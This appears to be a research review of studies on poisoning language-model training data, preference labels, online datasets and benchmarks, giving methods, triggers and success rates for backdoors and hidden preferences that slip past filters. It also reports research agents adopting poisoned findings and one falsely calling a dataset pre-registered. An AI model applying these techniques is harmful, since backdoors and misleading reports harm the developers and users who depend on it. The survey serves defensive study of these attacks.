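If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as the corpus grows, a developer who uses a shared corpus would gain no protection from mixing in more clean data. If an attack instead needed to poison a fixed 0.001% of the tokens, an attacker would have to get about 59 million tokens into a corpus of 5.9 trillion, the size that the Olmo team reported. That is about 35,000 documents as long as those of Souly and colleagues. If the count is constant, 250 documents are enough for this corpus and for one a hundredth the size. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, which announced the result, concluded that poisoning could be more feasible than people had believed.

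A developer who uses more of a shared corpus might be at greater risk. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, a developer who trained on the whole corpus would take in all 250, while a small developer who trained on a random sample of 100 billion tokens would take in one or two. To get 250 into the small developer's sample, the attacker would need about 37,500 in the full corpus.

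This argument may not hold for Olmo, because the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues tested was less than a twentieth the size of Olmo's. Nobody knows whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in a corpus that large. The order of training also matters, because clean text weakened the backdoor when it came after the poison but not when it was mixed in with it. Developers who finish pretraining with a carefully selected dataset, as the Olmo team did, may therefore get some protection, though none of these experiments tested such a stage.

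### A backdoor in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an AI agent take a harmful action. The agents carried out users' requests by writing terminal commands. The poisoned text was meant to make them write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could change the script at any time, so one backdoor could serve many purposes.

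The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% were poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data to make it an agent, using instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

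Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary string that already occurs on the computers the attacker wants to target. For this they used file paths containing the word "anthropic", and they tested the agents on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text.

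The headline success rates are 92.7% for the ordinary trigger at 4 billion parameters and 10.5% for the rare one. These are the shares of about 1,000 test prompts on which the agent wrote the malicious command *at least once in 32 attempts*. Single-attempt rates, which Hu and colleagues give in an appendix, are much lower. The table shows both measures after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

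| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues measured success over 32 attempts because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But repeated attempts on the same prompt help less than one might expect. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs, the rare trigger worked in 3.96% of single attempts. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, 1 − (1 − 0.0396)^32, or about 73%, of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 20.0% did, so some prompts must have been much more vulnerable than others. The single-attempt rate is the better figure to compare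 with attack success rates from other studies.

The backdoor was hard to notice. Poisoned models matched clean ones on standard benchmarks, and after post-training they wrote the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. Clean models never wrote it. Testing the base model would also have understated the danger. At 4 billion parameters, the 32-attempt figure for the ordinary trigger rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after instruction tuning, which taught the model the format of agent requests. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then made little difference.

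Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could put documents into the corpus but didn't know the model's architecture, the rest of its training data, its post-training or the format of its conversations. Zhang and colleagues made similar assumptions. Poison made without this knowledge could work on several developers' models that train on the same source, whereas poison that has to fit one developer's training recipe would probably fail on the others.

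The table shows results for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text. With the other kind, the ordinary trigger reached only 3.2% at 4 billion parameters, even with 32 attempts.

### Whether the count or the rate matters

The results of Hu and colleagues seem at first to contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough. They also tried smaller amounts of poison, and 250 documents produced no successes after post-training at any of the three model sizes. The largest model responded slightly to 2,500 documents, with the rare trigger working at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts.

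Hu and colleagues used much shorter poisoned documents, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. But length can't be the whole explanation, because 2,500 of the short documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 long ones. Hu and colleagues also tested a more specific behaviour, writing a particular command rather than producing gibberish, and measured it after post-training. The number of documents needed may well stay constant as the corpus grows, but be much higher for some behaviours than for others.

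Three of the smaller-dose runs come close to a direct test. Each used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, but the models and their corpora differed in size:

| Model size | Corpus (tokens) | Poison rate | At least one hit in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results should be similar if only the count mattered, and should fall from top to bottom if only the rate mattered. Neither pattern appears, most likely because of chance, since each row is a single training run. In the main experiment, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the same recipe gave results from 3.8% to 20.0% for this trigger, so the single runs here do little to settle the dispute.

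Other studies differ more clearly on whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a constant number of poisoned examples had similar effects in reinforcement learning datasets of different sizes. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that the success of a fine-tuning attack followed the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

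The use of triggers could explain much of this. Souly and colleagues tested attacks with triggers, while Draganov and colleagues compared count with percentage for an attack that gave the model a general liking for something, with no trigger. As noted earlier, in a model that has learned its corpus perfectly, a rare trigger shifts nearly all the weight to the poisoned documents, however many clean ones there are. A general preference has to compete with all the other text on the subject, and a larger corpus usually contains more of it. If this explanation is right, an attacker who wants to promote a product without a trigger needs to supply a certain share of the text about that product, not of the whole corpus.

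General damage to a model's quality also seems to depend on the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with different poison rates and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. Here perplexity is a measure of how badly the model predicts real text, so an increase means a worse model. The damage followed an approximate power law:

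damage ≈ C × (poison rate)^a

Both C and the exponent a changed with model size and training length, and a was not a whole number. This was unexpected because a simple argument gives a = 2. A small amount of poison should move the model's parameters a distance proportional to the poison rate. The error curve is flat at the model's best setting, so a small move in any direction increases the error in proportion to the square of the distance.

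Halder and colleagues show that the argument can fail when rare examples carry much of the useful information. A learning method that limits the influence of extreme examples then discards useful information if the limit is tight and lets in more of the poison if it is loose. In their simplified model, a number q describes how common extreme examples are. Damage scales as the poison rate raised to the power q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful relative to parameters. For q = 3, these exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so cutting the poison rate to a tenth would cut the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 22 in the second. More clean data could therefore help a developer reduce this kind of harm. Halder and colleagues present the link from this model to real language models only as a hypothesis.

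Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 poisoned examples that all contained the name Michael. They meant the poison to make the model answer in German, but the model never did so when trained on those examples alone. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without that name, the model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none that didn't.

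Their explanation is that a model trained only on poison can't tell whether the behaviour goes with the task or with the trigger, because the two always appear together. Clean examples of the task without the trigger show the model that the behaviour goes with the trigger. In a second test, they kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The attack's success peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were, so neither a higher number nor a higher share of poisoned examples always helps the attacker. Below a minimum number of poisoned examples, however, even plenty of clean data produced no backdoor. A web corpus already contains a huge amount of text without the trigger, so this effect may help explain why dilution didn't protect the models of Souly and colleagues. It gives no reason to expect that adding more web text would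 strengthen the attack.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable after post-training

Hu and colleagues found that attacks worked better on larger models. For the ordinary trigger, the trend is fairly clear between the two largest sizes: the least successful of the three runs at 4 billion parameters (87.9%, with 32 attempts) beat the most successful at 1.7 billion (83.5%). For the rare trigger, the ranges overlap. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. However, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after instruction tuning.

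The studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, with no trigger, and checked which company's name the model assigned a higher probability in a sentence. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers many kinds of questions, so it could easily weaken a general preference, but it is less likely to affect the response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. Larger models may also be better at keeping a rare association separate from everything else they learn, which would help a backdoor survive but would not protect a general preference.

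The studies also differed in how much they trained each model. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for every model, so their smallest was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and their largest on only 25. Their trend could partly reflect this difference rather than model size. Graf and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so at a given poison rate, their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest. A shortage of poison therefore can't explain why the largest model kept less of the effect.

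Graf and colleagues also stopped after instruction tuning, while Hu and colleagues went on to preference tuning and reinforcement learning. This probably isn't the cause, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor was already at nearly full strength after instruction tuning. The content of the instruction tuning may matter more. Half of Hu and colleagues' main dataset taught terminal commands, which gave the model practice in the skill the backdoor requires, while Graf and colleagues used general chat and safety data.

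The model sizes in the two studies also barely overlap. Graf and colleagues used models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues used models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. A fair test would plant both behaviours in the same models, with the same number of training tokens per parameter and the same post-training. Until someone does this, there is little basis for predicting whether the largest commercial models are easier or harder to poison than these small ones.

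### One crawl, several developers

None of these studies ran several developers' full pipelines on the same poisoned crawl. Hu and colleagues used one architecture, one corpus and one post-training recipe, and varied the model's size. Zhang and colleagues did much the same. Souly and colleagues used more than one family of models, but also changed the planted behaviour and the training set-up from one family to the next. All three put the poison directly into the training data, so it never passed through different developers' filters.

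Even among models trained with the same recipe, the attack's success rate varied widely. In the three runs by Hu and colleagues at 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary trigger's success rate with 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Real developers differ in far more than the random choices that vary between runs, so the same poison might harm one badly and barely affect another.

A small version of the missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers could insert the same poisoned documents into a private copy of a Common Crawl snapshot, process it with the published methods behind FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3, then pretrain a model on each of the three resulting corpora and apply a different post-training recipe to each model. Hu and colleagues pretrained each 4-billion-parameter model in about 4.5 days on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At that scale, three runs for each corpus would take about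 15,600 chip-hours of pretraining.

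## Experiments that give one poisoned dataset to several developers' models

Fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than pretraining a new one, so researchers can fine-tune several developers' models on the same poisoned dataset and compare the results. Like the pretraining experiments, most of these tests start with the poison already in the training data, but they also show whether it changes different models in a similar way.

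### Hidden preferences in instruction data

Draganov and colleagues tried to make models favor one of four targets (Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) using training data that never mentions it. They took the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, an open instruction dataset, and had a *teacher* model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, write brief answers under a hidden instruction to feel positively about the target. The researchers then removed any answer that contained words associated with the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling" for the UK, or in which another AI model detected sympathy for it. The remaining answers looked like data for teaching a model to be concise. For example, the UK dataset pairs a question about what an API is with the answer "A software intermediary."

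They then fine-tuned four *student* models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and the Allen Institute's OLMo-2-13B. They asked each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. The attack worked for nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. Students trained on answers written without the hidden instruction almost never named the target. The main exception was that GPT-4.1 couldn't write an effective pro-Stalin dataset, possibly because its safety training kept it from playing the part.

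Draganov and colleagues also trained student models from three families on 20,000 examples written by Gemma-3. The table shows how often each student named the target. Students trained on clean data never named it.

| Student | Developer | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | Google | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba | 96% | 12% |

All three students moved in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. Qwen was the most affected by the Reagan data and the least affected by the Catholicism data, so one can't rank these models by overall vulnerability. Belonging to the teacher's model family didn't predict the effect either, since Gemma-4 barely responded to Reagan data that an earlier Gemma had generated. Some of the spread may be chance, because computing costs limited how many runs the researchers could repeat, but chance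 alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 6% and 96%.

A larger test targeting 30 public figures gave similarly uneven results. GPT-4.1 Mini generated the data, and the student models were three sizes of Gemma-3. The attack raised mentions of many of the figures and worked better on larger models. The smaller models tended to shift more towards figures they already favoured, but this pattern was weak in the largest model.

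The main datasets were 100% poisoned, which favours the attacker. The effect depended on the share of answers that were poisoned, so someone who slips a few hundred into a large mixed collection would probably achieve little. The follow-up post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* reports no effect from a dataset that was half poisoned answers to open-ended prompts and half clean answers. A wholly poisoned dataset is still possible in practice, because a dataset builder can have one model write all the answers, and anyone who controls that model's hidden instructions can then poison every one.

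A version with a trigger did survive dilution with clean data. The teacher rewrote 25,000 prompts with a hidden bias toward Reagan and answered them with a hidden bias toward Catholicism. The researchers then added 25,000 clean examples. All four original students named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned an unrelated subject such as jazz. The reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger for Reagan, worked much worse.

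None of the data filters that Draganov and colleagues tried reliably stopped the attack, even when the filter had a full description of it.

### Why these preferences cross between model families

Phantom Transfer adapts subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one experiment, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained only on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect largely required the two to share a base model. Numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano didn't affect a Qwen2.5 student, although two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, did pass preferences to each other.

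Later experiments found that number sequences can carry a trait from one model family to another, but only weakly. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model with a preference for cats write a million number sequences, and trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, the Llama model hadn't named the cat in any of 1,000 answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also reports statistically significant transfer between small Pythia and OLMo models.

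*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A hidden instruction to love owls shifts a model's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model with the same internals can fit those numbers better by shifting in the same direction, which also makes it like owls. Part of the direction is specific to each model, so one model's numbers don't reliably teach a different model to like owls.

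Ordinary language contains more that a different model can learn from. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as *grace* and *reverence*, and found that about one in 200 of the Catholicism examples released by Draganov and colleagues contained at least one. The pro-Stalin data often used the phrase "forging ahead". Models from different developers were trained on much the same text, so they presumably learned similar associations for such words.

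In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues found more support for this explanation. They scored each training example by how closely it matched a model's internal pattern for liking a given animal. Examples with high scores changed student models the most when the data was ordinary answers, but the score didn't predict an example's effect when the data was number sequences, even though the numbers did transmit the preference. They also found a way to select the most influential examples. Doing so strengthened transfer from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 3-billion-parameter one when the data was ordinary language, but not when it was numbers.

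But hints in the wording may not fully explain the effect. The attack still worked after another model paraphrased every answer, and Draganov and colleagues say they can't identify the poison in the data even when they know the target. They also produced a dataset by directly altering the teacher's internal activity. Its answers openly contained praise for the target, but it usually had a weaker effect than the filtered data.

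Ordinary language also doesn't carry every trait across model families. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary Alpaca prompts. Training on these answers improved another Qwen model's letter counting, but Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 9.5% after the same training, against 9.3% for a control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on counting questions, so it could learn the skill. Perhaps a teacher's choice of words can convey an opinion but not the ability to count letters.

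An attacker who wants to affect several developers therefore faces a trade-off. Number sequences contain nothing a human reader would notice, but their effect is mostly limited to one model family. Ordinary language affects models across families more easily, but it leaves traces that a person might learn to recognise.

### How much the training method matters

Two developers could get very different results from the same model and the same data if they fine-tuned the model differently. Feng and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps them fixed and trains a small add-on. After training on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, and a student with the smallest possible add-on named it 87% of the time. With the Catholicism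 data from Phantom Transfer, the figures were 14% with full fine-tuning and about 53% with a small add-on.

This was surprising because LoRA usually limits how much fine-tuning changes a model. Feng and colleagues suggest that a small add-on can't memorise thousands of individual sequences, so it learns the simple preference behind them. A fully fine-tuned student can memorise them, but it also picked up a preference when trained on enough different examples. After a million sequences, one such student named the owl 86% of the time.

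These results are close to worst cases, because Feng and colleagues reported each method at the learning rate that transmitted the preference most strongly. When they chose the learning rate by how well the student predicted new sequences, as a developer might, the student still picked up cat and dolphin preferences at low ranks, but mostly didn't pick up owl and dog preferences. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, also matters. Clarke and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor never appeared in a small Gemma model trained with LoRA when they replaced the common AdamW optimizer with a simpler one.

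### Ten poisoned examples in twelve models

The poison in Phantom Transfer is hard to see but makes up much of the dataset. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that uses a small amount of more obvious poison. The attack makes a model insert chosen content, such as the name of a country, whenever a user asks for a certain kind of text. The request itself sets off the behaviour, so the attacker doesn't need to plant a trigger.

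The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi), with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones, in which the answer was a poem containing the chosen content. The 16 versions of the attack varied the type of content (a year, an animal, a place or a person's name), whether it was one fixed word or anything from that category, and whether it appeared once or five times in each poisoned poem.

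Across all models and versions, the content appeared in 38.8% of the poems the models wrote afterwards. Averages for individual models ranged from 25.9% for Mistral-7B to 52.2% for Qwen-2-14B. The content rarely appeared in other tasks, with an average of 0.47% of answers and a maximum of 6.6% for any one model and version. Scores on general benchmarks changed by about one percentage point on average, so a developer who checked only those would probably notice nothing.

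The models' averages differed by a factor of two, and the version of the attack mattered more than the size of the model. For example, poems with five mentions worked about twice as well as poems with one. This would help an attacker who doesn't know which models will train on the data, since a well-designed version is likely to have some effect on most of them.

Sun and colleagues also report that 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configuration. The most effective version of the dataset could differ between models, so one dataset may not have pushed all 11 above 70%. The researchers also trained all the models in a similar way, making up to six passes over the data and training only on the answers. When they trained on the prompts as well, the attack became much weaker. Developers train their models in different ways, so their results would probably vary more.

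### Flipped preference labels

An attacker can poison preference data without writing any text, by switching which of two answers is labeled better. Training adjusts a reward model's scores to make the recorded preferences more probable under the Bradley-Terry formula, so a flipped label raises the worse answer's score and lowers the better one's. A chat model trained to get high scores from that reward model then learns the error.

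*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the chat model without a reward model. It teaches the chat model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than a reference copy of the model does. A flipped label therefore pushes the chat model directly towards the worse answer.

With either method, a label has more influence if the model didn't expect it. Suppose the model gives the better answer a 95% chance of being preferred. An honest label then pulls the model towards that answer with a weight of only 0.05, because there is little left to learn, while a flipped label pulls it the other way with a weight of 0.95. The total change is 1, and it would also be 1 at any other starting probability. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved this for a simplified form of DPO in which each answer has a fixed list of numerical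 features and the model learns only how to weigh them. One flip changes the gradient, which determines the direction of training, by

β × (features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected answer)

Here β is a DPO setting that controls how closely the model stays to the reference copy. Suppose an attacker wants training to end at a particular target model, and let G be the pull that honest data would exert on a model already at that target. The flips have to cancel G. Each answer's list of features has a length of at most 1, so one flip can cancel at most 2β, which means that

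number of flips ≥ (length of G) / (2β)

The attack may take more flips in practice, because the available pairs may not push in the right direction. Features also differ between models, so flips that cancel G in one might leave a large remainder in another. A full language model's features change during training, which the simplified version leaves out.

An attacker can also add new pairs instead of flipping existing ones. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analysed how many added pairs it takes to force a model to behave in a chosen way. According to Yang and colleagues, the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, so more honest data does protect against this attack. Nika and colleagues also found that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than reward-model training does, especially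 when the attacker's target is far from that model.

Experiments on such attacks predate this theory. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr used poisoned feedback to plant universal backdoors in language models. PoisonBench, from 2024, is a benchmark for backdoors with explicit triggers, and Wu and colleagues tested flipped labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method for converting a poisoned dataset into one that has fewer flipped labels but would produce the same reward model.

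In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed how much it matters which labels are flipped. They trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about safety, and identified features inside a reward model that respond to safe or harmful content. They then flipped the labels of the pairs that did most to teach safety. The table shows the resulting safety scores, out of 100, for reward models built on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2.

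| Labels flipped | 1B, random pairs | 1B, chosen pairs | 3B, random pairs | 3B, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 93.9 | 82.2 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 75.1 |

Flipping about 500 well-chosen labels did far more damage than flipping 5,000 at random, and the models' scores for ordinary chat hardly changed. But this attacker could search the whole dataset and flip any label in it. A single dishonest annotator sees only a small part of a dataset, so would find it much harder to choose the most damaging pairs.

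Another method doesn't change any labels. *Logit-linear selection*, which Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, picks pairs from an existing preference dataset that happen to favour a hidden preference. It gives each pair a score:

[log P(preferred, with instruction) − log P(rejected, with instruction)] − [log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)]

P is the probability that a teacher model assigns to an answer, and the instruction tells the teacher to have the preference. A high score means that the instruction raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The attacker keeps only the pairs with the highest scores and publishes them as a smaller dataset in which every record is genuine.

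According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the hidden preferences transfer to different student models. Feng and colleagues found that the effect was absent at low values of β and stronger at higher ones. There is less evidence that flipped labels would harm several developers' models. Shi and colleagues used two models from one family, and Yang and colleagues tested their algorithms on synthetic data and on features computed from one public preference dataset.

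### Poisoned datasets that agents find online

An attacker can also reach several developers' systems without affecting their training. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether a poisoned dataset could mislead AI agents that look for data online to answer a research question. They took real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and altered copies of them to support false conclusions. One dataset contained real records of traffic stops in Philadelphia up to 2018. They added invented records up to 2024 that showed a false trend for Black drivers. Each altered dataset came with a description that argued for the false conclusion.

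To avoid spreading misinformation, the researchers kept the datasets in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. They gave the agents a search tool that showed these repositories as if they were public, alongside real public data. One researcher made the poisoned data and another wrote the prompts, which never mentioned a dataset. The researchers ran each of three agents 150 times and counted an agent as fully misled if it adopted the poisoned findings in its report without any caveat.

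| Agent | Fully misled | Flagged signs of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| All 450 runs | 49.6% | 6.0% |

Agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84.2% of runs. Datasets that contradicted the real finding did about as well as datasets that exaggerated it. Some agents made the poisoned dataset sound more credible than its description did, and one claimed that it belonged to a pre-registered study. When agents flagged a problem, they usually attributed it to honest error.

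The share of runs with a poisoned conclusion fell from 61.3% with a one-sentence prompt to 26.7% with a long prompt that asked for critical analysis. With the long prompt, the agents downloaded the dataset less often or dropped it for reasons such as a lack of peer review, but they didn't become reliably better at noticing manipulation. A checklist for verifying a dataset's origins worked much better, reducing the attack's rate of full success to zero.

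The search tool may have made the poisoned data easier to find than it would be on the open web. But the attacker in this experiment didn't try to improve the dataset's search ranking or fake its download counts, and a real attacker could do both.

### Trained-in and looked-up poison

Poisoned data reaches several companies' systems more easily when agents look it up than when it is in training data. It doesn't have to get past each company's training-data filters, and its effect doesn't depend on training settings. The agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all read the same false description, and whether it misled them depended mainly on whether they found the dataset and how they used it.

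Poisoned data is also easier to trace when an agent looks it up than when a model is trained on it. An agent's log records which dataset it used, but a model has no record of where a trained-in preference came from. Shah and colleagues tested text that a model reads while working and found that hidden influence usually came from framing, word choice and emphasis, which a person could recognise afterwards. The influence could still be strong. They started with 100 neutral-looking instructions and, for each choice they gave a Gemma model, removed any that a filter flagged as favouring one option. With the best of the remaining instructions, the model chose an option it normally avoided in 58% of runs, up from 3%. The same model had written the instructions, so the test doesn't show whether such wording would work on another developer's model.

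Poisoned data that an agent looks up affects only the questions that lead the agent to it, while a preference trained into a model can show up in any conversation. The looked-up data is also easier to remove, though reports based on it may remain in circulation. Gyevnár and colleagues warn that AI companies may collect a poisoned dataset of this kind and train models on it, and that published findings based on the dataset could make it look more trustworthy to the next agent.

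### Uneven effects and correlated failure

Poison can cause strongly correlated failures even if it affects some models much more than others. The highest and lowest averages from PoisonForge were 52.2% and 25.9%. If 1% of users' requests are for poems and the planted content appears nowhere else, those two models would fail on 0.52% and 0.26% of all requests. Because both fail only on poems, they would fail together on about one request in 740. That is 100 times as often as if their failures were unrelated, when they would fail together on about one request in 74,000. This assumes that the two models fail independently on any given poem. The overlap would be larger if the same titles tended to set off both.

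The protection a user gets from consulting several models depends on how the effect is spread among them. Suppose someone asks the three students from Phantom Transfer a favourite-leader question and accepts any answer that at least two give. If the models err independently at the measured rates, the answer will be Reagan about 73% of the time. This is worse than the 59% chance from picking one model at random, because two of the three models are badly affected. For Catholicism, where no student exceeded 40%, the same vote reduces the error rate from 30% to about 21%.

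Uneven effects make it harder for an attacker to harm one particular developer, because success with one model is a poor predictor of success with another. They matter less to an attacker who only wants to harm a few of a dozen developers, no matter which, and can test the poison on open models first. Uneven effects can also help defenders, since a large disagreement between models may mean that something is wrong. But a second model will often make the same mistake as the first. Even Codex, the least affected of the three research agents, was fully misled in almost a third of its runs, so a scientist who used it to check a poisoned report from Gemini could easily get the same false answer.

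## Experiments with poisoned benchmarks

A bad benchmark can harm many developers in two ways. Some may train models on it, or on data that someone built to raise scores on it, and those models may learn whatever the builder planted. Others may only use its scores to choose between models, datasets or methods, and a wrong score can lead them to a wrong choice. Researchers have tested the first route on small models, and a version of the second on experimental coding agents. The best evidence on how wrong scores affect people's choices comes from accidental errors in widely used benchmarks.

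### Data that raises a score and plants a backdoor

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one dataset could both raise a model's benchmark score and plant a backdoor. Most backdoor attacks only try to preserve the model's ordinary performance, which gives developers no reason to use the attacker's data. A dataset that raises a well-known benchmark score gives every developer that wants a higher score a reason to adopt it, so the attacker doesn't have to get it into each company's training set.

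One test used FalseReject, a benchmark of harmless requests on sensitive topics that models often refuse by mistake. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B on 13,300 examples, 266 of which paired a harmless question about preventing self-harm or reducing harm from drug use with a flat refusal. The other examples on sensitive topics had helpful answers. The resulting model scored 90.3% on the benchmark, compared with 53.0% for the same model trained on general data alone. But it refused 91.7% of new harmless questions about the two targeted subjects. The benchmark had no questions on those subjects, so these refusals didn't affect the score.

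Wu and colleagues used two other benchmarks. In MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the trigger was a change in how the answer options were labelled, which made the model pick option A. The researchers tested this only on questions where A was wrong. In TweetEval, the model classifies tweets as positive, neutral or negative. The trigger was any text about AI, which the model then classified as negative.

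The experiments covered all three tasks on both Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 4B, in five scenarios. The ranges in the table include results from both models and all three tasks.

| Scenario | Rise in score (percentage points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker poisons training data and leaves the test alone | 2.3 to 37.3 | 91.7% to 100% |
| The attacker poisons the test questions, and the developer trains on them | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87.3% to 100% |
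| The attacker poisons the test questions, and the developer trains on AI-written paraphrases of them | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94.3% to 100% |
| The attacker poisons the test questions, and the developer trains on paraphrases after removing those too close to the originals | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90.3% to 100% |
| The attacker controls both the training data and the test, and the developer keeps them apart | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82.3% to 100% |

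The score rose in all 30 combinations. Attack success rates ranged from 82.33% to 100%, at poison rates of 2% for FalseReject, 5% for MMLU and 10% for TweetEval.

When the attacker controlled both the training data and the test, they put the backdoor only in the training data. For MMLU and TweetEval, the attacker also worded the instructions in both the training data and the test to hint at the right answer. Models that learned the hint scored over 99%, so a developer would credit the dataset with an improvement that came mostly from the hint.

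Paraphrasing the test questions didn't remove the backdoor, because the triggers were part of the question's format or subject. Three commercial AI models that paraphrased MMLU questions always kept the labelling of the options and almost always kept AI as the subject. When the researchers tried rare strings and invisible characters as triggers instead, the models dropped every string and nearly every character. The filter for close copies didn't remove the format or subject triggers either, because it compared sequences of words. Two standard poison filters, which look for unusual inputs and for answers that are hard for the model to learn, also failed, because the poisoned examples looked more ordinary than the clean ones.

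The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on whether they are in the training set or the test set. For Qwen on TweetEval, poisoning 100 of 10,000 training examples (1%) gave a success rate of at least 99%. Poisoning 2% of the test questions instead gave a success rate below 8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the smaller test set covered too narrow a range of texts about AI.

Poisoning preference data was much less effective. When 10% of the pairs used for direct preference optimization were poisoned, the attack success rate reached only 30% for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Both models had learned to rank the attacker's answer above the alternative in over 98% of the poisoned training pairs, but they seldom wrote such answers.

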